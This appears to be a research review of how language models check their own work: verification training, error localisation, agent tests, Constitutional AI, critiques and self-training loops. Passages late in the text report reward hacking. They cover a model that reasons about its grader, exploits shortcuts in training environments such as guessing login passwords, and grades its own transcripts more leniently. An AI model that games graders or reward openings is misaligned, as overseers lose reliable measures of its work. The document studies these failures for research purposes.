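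Ambiguity in some of these sentences can explain only part of the correlation. Models that share a defensible minority reading count as sharing an error, but there were still only 2.67 effective judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different developers. Kohli also tried better ways of combining the votes, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

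The effective number does not show how often all the judges are wrong at once. Three models that each err on half of all items, with no correlation between any two of them, can all err together at different rates. If their errors are fully independent, all three err on 12.5% of items. If either one or all three of them err on each item, with each possible combination equally common, all three err on 25%. If either none or two of them err on each item, again with each combination equally common, they never all err together.

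Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the pairwise correlations between their errors cannot determine how often all of them fail on the same question. When every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can succeed. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2%, more than twice the rate that standard statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always chose the right answer, but when the options were removed, every model failed on 10 of them. When many models choose among a few options, one of them will often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often all of them fail.

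Adding weaker models for the sake of diversity can lower accuracy. On a hard academic test, majority voting was tried with all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models, and the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Diversity helped when the models were similarly accurate. On the same test, combining answers from three such models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. In mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

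## Training and tools that improve self-checking

Adding more models helps little when they make the same mistakes. Developers can instead train a model to judge its own answers better, or let it test them by running programs. The results are also evidence about whether the limits on self-evaluation are inherent to language models or come from how developers train them. Tsui's explanation for the blind spot, that training examples rarely contain corrections, suggests that training is responsible. The usual method for training reasoning models also suggests this, because it rewards them for right answers but not for judging answers correctly. According to *FABSVer* (2026), recent studies indicate that models trained this way are often overconfident about what they write.

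### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning makes the outputs that earn a model higher rewards more likely. To train self-verification, developers start with questions that have known answers and repeat four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, and a simple program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known one.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and one of its answers and asks whether the answer is correct.
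3. The model gives several verdicts, and each verdict that matches the program's mark earns a reward.
4. An update makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version of the last step, the strength of the update depends on each verdict's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model judges one wrong answer eight times and rejects it twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two rejections then have an advantage of 1.73 and the six acceptances one of −0.58, so the update favours rejection. But if the model accepts the answer all eight times, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that answer. Training on an answer can therefore make the model reject it more often only if the model already rejects it sometimes. Otherwise,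 the model can only learn to reject it from training on other answers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, found that a simple reward for correct verdicts was ineffective. As the model improved, right answers came to dominate the training data, so it could earn most of the reward by accepting everything. They therefore made the reward depend on how many of the model's answers to the same question were right:

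reward for accepting a right answer = 2 × wrong answers / all answers

reward for rejecting a wrong answer = 2 × right answers / all answers

If six of eight answers are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Judging every answer correctly earns 6 in total, but accepting all eight or rejecting all eight earns only 3, so a model can no longer gain from being generally lenient or strict.

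However, the formula gives no reward for rejecting a wrong answer when all the answers to a question are wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, drop such questions from verification training because they are usually too hard for the model to learn much from. A model is also most likely to repeat the same error every time on these questions, so neither method trains directly on the errors that most worry sceptics of self-evaluation.

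### Gains in checking and solving

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained two models to solve mathematics problems and verify solutions: Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They compared each with a copy trained only to solve problems. Across five sets of problems, the added verification training raised average accuracy on a single attempt by 0.7 points for the larger model and 3.7 points for the smaller one.

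It is harder to tell how much the checking improved. The larger model's verdicts on its own solutions to MATH500 problems were correct 87.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% when the original model judged the same solutions. But the trained model solved about 84% of these problems, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored almost as well. On the 2024 AIME competition, the smaller model's verdicts were correct 56.7% of the time. It solved 43% of the problems, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored about the same.

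Using the verdicts to choose among a model's answers gives better evidence that the verdicts are informative. Each model answered every problem 16 times, and each attempt added 1 + *αs* votes to its answer, where *s* is the probability of "Yes" when the model checks that attempt and *α* sets how much the check counts. This beat plain majority voting in nine of ten comparisons and raised the smaller model's AIME score from 52.0% to 57.7%. However, the gain depended on *α*. On MATH500, the smaller model gained 2.6 points with an *α* of 0.1 and nothing with an *α* of 1.

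Chen, Wang and colleagues separated the two skills more cleanly by training some copies of a model only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions. They also alternated between the two kinds of training. They used three Qwen2.5 models and six sets of mathematics problems, and tested checking by having the models judge another model's solutions.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
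|---|---|---|---|
| **Solving accuracy** | | | |
| Trained only to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Trained only to verify | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| **Judging accuracy** | | | |
| Before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Trained only to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained only to verify | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained only to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to check needed about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Training to check also made the model much better at recovering when researchers started it off with a partial solution that contained mistakes, while training to solve hardly helped. This supports the view that part of the blind spot comes from training.

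Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make models better at checking answers. Their results for the two smaller models fit this, but the largest model gained almost as much judging accuracy from learning to solve (4.4 points) as from learning to verify (5.0 points). The smallest model gained 16.7 points from learning to verify, so the benefit shrank with size. It may shrink further in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which neither study tested.

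### Tasks without an answer key

Both methods take their correct verdicts from known answers, as does the similar one in *Trust, But Verify* (2025). *S²R* (2025) differs slightly in that a smaller model learned from example checks written by leading models. The researchers kept only the checks that correctly judged whether the answer was right. Most of the models tended to solve the problem again even when instructed to check the answer without doing so.

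A business plan or a piece of literary criticism has no known answer to compare a verdict with, so step 3 of the training cannot produce a reward. Developers then need people or another model to supply the verdicts. *FABSVer* reports that one earlier system used people. Training on mathematics might also make a model a better checker in other fields, but neither Zhang, Xu and colleagues nor Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this.

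In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B base models to answer open-ended requests and predict how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would score each answer, from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training alternated between two phases. The first rewarded the model for good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the researchers replaced the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trained it only on those scores, not on the text of the answers. They repeated this cycle 15 times with only 160 examples.

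The measure of success is

agreement = (1 − average error / 9)²

On one set of requests, the Qwen model's agreement was already 0.63 before training, with only a few examples in the prompt, and training raised it to 0.73. A comparison method with about 5,000 examples reached 0.68. Zhang, Shan and colleagues infer that the model mostly had the ability already and that training brought it out. That would explain why so few examples were enough. But 0.63 is modest agreement, because a model that missed every score by two points would still get 0.60. If GPT-5.4 gives most answers similar scores, a model could reach 0.63 without distinguishing its better answers from its worse ones.

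The study calls this measure calibration, but it compares the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's scores, which can be wrong. If GPT-5.4 gives a false answer a 9 for correctness, the model is rewarded for predicting a 9, so it learns to predict the judge's mistakes as well as its sound judgments. The model's predictions also moved closer to scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it had not just learned GPT-5.4's quirks. It could still have learned mistakes that all three judges share, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the predictions with human ratings.

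### Finding the faulty step

A model that detects a wrong answer still has to find the mistake and correct it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately, without additional training. They had eight models answer questions on mathematics, science and common sense, writing their reasoning one step at a time. If a check found the answer wrong, the model named the first faulty step, the system deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

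Larger models were generally better at finding the faulty step. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters pointed to a step after the first error 49% of the time, compared with 33% for the one with 70 billion. Three Claude models jointly determined where the first error was, and all three agreed in 68% of cases. Locating the error precisely mattered because a model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when the text it continued from had no errors.

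The models were weakest at deciding whether an answer was wrong. To check an answer, a model wrote questions about the facts and calculations behind it, answered them without looking at the solution, and then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how well each model checked its first answers and how many percentage points of accuracy it gained from up to ten rounds of correction, using either its own verdicts or perfect ones from an outside source.

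| Model | Errors caught | Right answers accepted | Gain, outside verdict | Gain, own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 76% | 29.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 76% | 68% | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 43% | 93% | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 90% | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52% | 90% | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 92% | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 91% | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85% | 96% | 18.5 | 22.2 |

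Samanta and colleagues conclude that scale does not consistently improve verification. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the middle-sized model caught the largest share of its errors. Model family mattered more than size, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model was far better at checking than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The gains with an outside verdict overstate what finding the faulty step can achieve, because a model that is repeatedly told its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong can reach the right one by elimination. The GPT-OSS models' high gains with their own verdicts may also overstate this. Samanta and colleagues switched off these models' usual hidden reasoning when they wrote their solutions, and the larger model wrote about 500 tokens per first answer but about 10,000 per problem when checking. Some of its gain probably came from reasoning about the problem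 at length for the first time. It could also use its notes from the check when it tried again, which it could not do in the test with outside verdicts.

### When better formatting looks like self-correction

A revised answer can also score higher without being any better. Automatic graders look for the final answer in a certain place or format and mark the response wrong if they can't find it. If a model reaches its output limit before stating its answer, then states it when asked to review its work, the model appears to have corrected a mistake.

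Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this by splitting the change in accuracy after revision into three parts:

total change = change where both answers are readable + right answers that become readable − right answers that become unreadable

Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU after reviewing its answers, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions where the grader could read both the first and second answers. Only those 0.8 points can count as the model changing its answer. The grader could not read about a fifth of the first answers.

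A review that makes an answer readable to the grader might also correct it. To test for this, Chen, Qu and Wang took the model's reasoning from before and after the review and forced the model to end each with an option letter. The gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, so formatting explains most of it but perhaps not all. Across the eight model and task combinations with many unreadable answers, forcing a letter removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the part from readable answers.

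Formatting can also make self-correction look more harmful than it is. When a 2-billion-parameter model reviewed its work on school mathematics, its score fell by 21.3 points with prompts that often caused answers to break off early, but by only 1.7 points with better prompts. When both the original and revised answers were readable, models with 4 billion parameters or more seldom changed their answers, while the two smallest models changed more of them, which usually lowered their scores. The same confound could affect verification training, because a model rewarded for correct verdicts also learns to state them in a form the grader can read.

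### Agents that run code and tests

Many models now work as agents that can run commands on a computer and see the results. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how ten such agents check their work on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. They identified when an agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution on a fresh computer and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the agent's own checks with the test result.

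The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although they were not instructed to. On average, these checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those. When a check reported a problem, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when the checks reported none, it was right only 51.5% of the time. The table shows seven of the agents; the fifth column is calculated from the second and third.

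| Agent | First solution right | Errors exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Unexposed errors, share of all first solutions | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 27% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 27% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 36.1% | 28% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 30% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 25% | 78.7% |
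| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 21% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 26% | 78.7% |

The stronger agents generally exposed a smaller share of their errors. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models without tools, but Samanta and colleagues did not. The stronger agents also made far fewer errors, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In all ten agents, between 21% and 30% of first solutions contained an error that the checks did not expose. The stronger agents' main advantages were better first solutions and much better repairs.

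These figures cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's final accuracy is about ten points higher than repairs of the exposed errors alone would give, so it must also have fixed some errors that this round did not expose. An error counts as exposed if it appeared in a check's output, even if the agent overlooked it, so some repairs may have failed because the agent didn't notice the error. Three language models classified the checks, and they agreed fully with human corrections in only 77% to 87% of a small sample.

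Luo and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model produce a solution and GLM-5.2 check and repair it. They then trained the smaller model on GLM-5.2's part of the work in the cases that passed the official test. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points in three models, more than when the models were trained to imitate GLM-5.2's work from start to finish. Because the official tests determined which solutions were correct, this method also depends on tasks with a known standard of success.

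### What a passed test proves

Luo and colleagues counted a check only if the agent obtained external evidence, so merely declaring a solution correct did not count. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first proof looked finished, but the proof-checking program rejected line 13, and GLM-5.2 then found and fixed a faulty step. The program applied fixed rules, so the result did not depend on whether GLM-5.2 found the proof convincing. Other checks provide facts about the agent's surroundings. For example, running a script that is supposed to wait for a database may show that it fails to connect, even if the script looked right to the agent.

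The result of a test is external evidence even if the model wrote the test, but the model still decides what to test and what result counts as correct. Suppose a user wants a program that counts the days of a booking, including both the first and the last, but the model misreads the request and leaves out the last day. For a booking from the 1st to the 10th, the program returns 9, and the model writes a test that checks for 9. The test passes, which shows that the program does what the model intended, but the user wanted 10.

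Citing other research, Luo and colleagues note that tests written by agents often provide weak evidence, and that models can struggle to write tests that distinguish correct programs from realistically faulty ones. Their own results don't show how often agents miss errors because their work and their tests reflect the same misreading of the task. Many of the missed errors may come from tests that were too narrow, such as one that only confirms that a file exists. An agent could catch those errors by testing more thoroughly, but to expose a misreading of the task it needs an expected result from another source, such as the user's examples or tests that someone else wrote.

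## Using a model's own judgments to train it

A reply to a dangerous request has no answer key, so developers need people or another model to judge it. Human judgments are expensive. They may also stop being informative once models match their supervisors, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026). AI feedback avoids both problems if the model's judgments are good enough.

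### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a study from Anthropic, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People supplied only 16 written principles for each phase of training and a few worked examples. The method has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to elicit harm, such as one for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
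2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times, drawing a principle each time.
3. The researchers train a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each request, and a feedback model judges which of them fits a principle better.
5. A preference model learns from these judgments to score answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

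People supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and the feedback model supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness. Its judgments were the probabilities it assigned to the options "(A)" and "(B)", as with P(True). When it reasoned in writing first, these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduced the influence of any single judgment.

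To find out whether a model could do this job, they tested models of different sizes on 438 prepared pairs of replies. Larger models picked the better reply more often, and did better still when they reasoned first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. However, every model judged the same pairs, whereas in training a stronger model also writes the replies, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the test.

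Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to one trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison slightly favored the finished assistant. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained why the assistant objected over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably favored evasive replies.

The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did about equally well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first. A better answer after self-criticism is therefore weak evidence that the model had identified what was wrong with the original.

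Too much training against the preference model also made the assistant worse. It became overly harsh and added stock phrases, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking quality once someone optimises for it.

Anthropic still uses the method. When the company published a new constitution for Claude in January, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training. People still take part as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, mentions workers who choose between responses.

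### Flaws that a model does not state

A judge that only picks the better answer gives people little to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI instead had models describe the flaws they found. The models' main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. For example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws and describe them, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the writer.

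Readers given eight of the model's critiques per summary reported about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had hidden on purpose, and readers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with the critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without them, so readers were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

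Saunders and colleagues compared five models, ranking their capability by their error on the training tasks. The more capable models wrote better critiques, but their summaries were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which readers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even when readers did find a flaw, critics had more trouble with summaries by stronger models. But the critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise, so stronger models were better at criticising their own work. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

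Saunders and colleagues made the models write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, so leniency could not affect the result. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that stronger models accept a larger share of their own errors. A model that can name a flaw when required to may still approve the answer when asked for a verdict. Their measure also relied on readers, who miss some flaws, and the training data included more critiques of the stronger models' summaries.

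To find out whether models could recognise flaws that they did not describe, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on one scale:

- **Generating** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing** is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each of two answers, a person judges how serious each stated flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

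Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it answers each question twice, independently, both answers are right on 36% of questions and exactly one is right on 48%. Only the 48% leave anything to choose. If the model's own rating picks the right answer in 80% of those cases and its critiques lead a person to it in 65%, then

discriminating = 36% + 0.80 × 48% = 74.4%

critiquing = 36% + 0.65 × 48% = 67.2%

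Both methods improve on the 60% from generating alone. The 7.2-point difference between them is the value of information that affects the model's rating but that its critiques don't convey to the person.

On summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that models at every scale were better at discriminating good work from bad than at critiquing it, and the gap did not shrink as models improved. Unstated knowledge of flaws may not explain the whole gap. A model might, for instance, recognise a careless writer's style and rate the summary down without finding anything wrong with it. On addition and a reading test, models did better at critiquing than at discriminating, perhaps because a check against the correct answer discarded the false critiques.

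A judge may rate a wrong answer lower than a right one but leave the flaw out of its critique. Better questions or training may get it to report the flaw. If the judge rates both answers equally because it cannot detect the error, it needs new information or a better method of checking.

Later work, including Gorbett and colleagues' probes of internal states and Tsui's test with the word "Wait", also suggests that models don't use all of their ability to judge their own work. But teaching models to explain flaws more fully would solve only part of the problem, because Samanta and colleagues' models were weakest at deciding whether an answer was wrong at all.

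### Filtering answers twice

A simple way to train on a model's verdicts is to keep the answers it accepts and discard the rest. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 98% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. To clean the data further, the developers can run the accepted answers past the same judge again:

| | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share wrong |
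|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After one pass | 882 | 60 | 6.4% |
| After two passes, independent mistakes | 864 | 36 | 4.0% |
| After two passes, repeated mistakes | 882 | 60 | 6.4% |

If the judge's mistakes are independent from one pass to the next, it has another 40% chance of catching each of the 60 remaining errors, so a second pass removes 24 of them. If it repeats the same mistakes, further passes remove none.

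The last row is probably closer to how large models behave. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 72B judge answers to school mathematics problems, 64 times each. For most answers, the verdict hardly varied.

### Several rounds of training

Once a model has trained on the answers it accepted, it can answer the questions again, judge the new answers and train on the ones it accepts. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. At every size, the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models did not keep improving for longer. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability of "Correct" instead of a written verdict, the gain disappeared after one round.

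Training raised the two smaller models' accuracy by more than filtering could explain, because it also taught them to put the answer in the required format. The gain from filtering was small even at first, at 1.8 to 4.1 points with written verdicts. Even the largest model began with a quarter of its answers wrong, so many errors probably remained when filtering stopped helping.

The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. Over the rounds of training, this rate rose for a few attempts but fell for many, so the models had stopped producing some right answers they used to give occasionally.

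Two control experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model helped explain the loss. There was no decline when the researchers filtered with the true answers. Using the stronger 72-billion-parameter model as the judge did not prevent the decline, because on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

### Why training favours the errors a judge accepts

If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the judge does not change, then after *n* rounds the probability of an answer *y* to a given question is

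pₙ(y) ∝ p₀(y) × A(y)ⁿ

Here p₀(y) is the starting probability of y, and A(y) is the rate at which the judge accepts y. The probabilities are rescaled after each round to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a plausible wrong answer 10% of the time and an obvious mistake 30% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 98% of the plausible wrong answers and 20% of the obvious mistakes.

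| Rounds of training | Right answer | Plausible wrong answer | Obvious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | under 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| 20 | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Accuracy rises by 17 points in the first round and four in the second, then stops rising. All the early improvement comes from removing the obvious mistake. After that, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are ones the judge accepts slightly more often than the right answer, and further training makes them more common. If the judge had accepted the right answer more often than either wrong one, accuracy would have kept rising towards 100%. So the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether it accepts some wrong answer more often than the right one.

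Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure, using a score instead of a verdict. It can also lead a model to often write things it rarely wrote before, such as the stock phrases in Constitutional AI. Anthropic monitors whether its models reason about how a grader will mark them. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 did so in most of the longer coding episodes, even though the prompts had not mentioned a grader. By the end, the rate was around 5% in the exercises meant to shape its values, where Anthropic considers such reasoning more worrying. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of the cases it flagged.

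### When updating stops being learning

In practice, accuracy can fall a long way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. One copy of the model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer then counts as correct, and the answering model earns a reward for matching it. The researchers tested the result on 500 separate problems with known answers, solving each problem eight times:

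| Round | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of eight right | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4, and by round 15 it had fallen by a third. It also rose, levelled off and then declined with five other self-training methods, and the same happened with a Llama model and on programming tasks.

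R-Zero rewards answers that match the model's most common answer, with no judge to evaluate them. When the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error. A judge can reject a popular answer, so R-Zero is a harsher test of self-training than training on a judge's verdicts. The experiments used models of only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether larger models would keep improving for longer.

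Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that requires no correct answers. After each round, they trained a very small language model on the text which that round had produced, then measured how well it predicted the text of the next one:

information gain = average prediction error on the new text − average prediction error on the old text

When the gain is near zero, the new round mostly repeats the previous one. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the gain had stayed below that level for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. Picking the best round using the correct answers would have raised it by less than one more point.

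The measure detects only repetition, so a round full of new mistakes would also count as a gain. Developers can use it to decide when to stop, but not to identify which of the model's judgments are wrong. To improve results further, Wang and colleagues added training examples from outside the loop, which raised their method's average on seven mathematics tests from 53.6% to 55.7%.

### Conditions for reliable AI feedback

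AI feedback improves as models become more capable only if the judge can still detect the improved model's errors. Bai and colleagues stated this condition in 2022 and added that the supervising model must remain aligned with its developers' goals. A fixed judge tends to become less reliable as the model it judges improves, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

Developers can overlook this because the training data may get cleaner anyway. Suppose the model in the filtering example improves until 95% of its answers are right, but the judge now accepts all of its remaining errors. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 931 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so 5.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. That is better than the earlier 6.4%, but without the judge it would have been 5.0%. To find out whether the feedback still helps, developers have to measure how many of the current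 model's errors the judge catches, using a sample that people or tests have checked.

External evidence makes the feedback less dependent on the judge. Song and colleagues found that using true answers prevented the loss of variety, while using a larger judge did not. Without such evidence, a model's verdicts can bring out what it has already learned but cannot teach it new facts. Reports of successful "self-improvement" may involve outside help, since Yang and colleagues' definition allows outside verifiers and teacher models as long as the process runs automatically.

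Critiques can bring in human evidence with less effort, provided that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reader can quickly check whether a story takes place in a video game. But Saunders and colleagues note that judging a critique of a plan to solve climate change may require answering economic questions as hard as the original question.

The feedback remains unreliable when the judge repeats its mistakes, makes the same mistakes as the model being trained, or consistently prefers some kinds of wrong answer. Running the judge more times, adding similar judges or training for more rounds then helps little or does harm. Bias towards a model's own work could make this worse. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done.

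Anthropic's training of Mythos 5.1 shows what can happen when the checker is weaker than the model. Part of the training took place in simulated computer environments, where the model earned rewards for completing tasks. Some tasks opened with a login screen but provided no password, and the model could earn a reward by guessing one. An audit found that about half of the environments rewarded such shortcuts or left an opening for them. Anthropic had tested the environments before use, but the older models it tested them with were not capable enough to find some of the openings, and it had not retested the older environments after improving its procedure. It removed the affected environments from later training runs. It also found that weaker models could discover more of the openings with much more computing time and better instructions, so a weaker checker can make up for some of its disadvantage.
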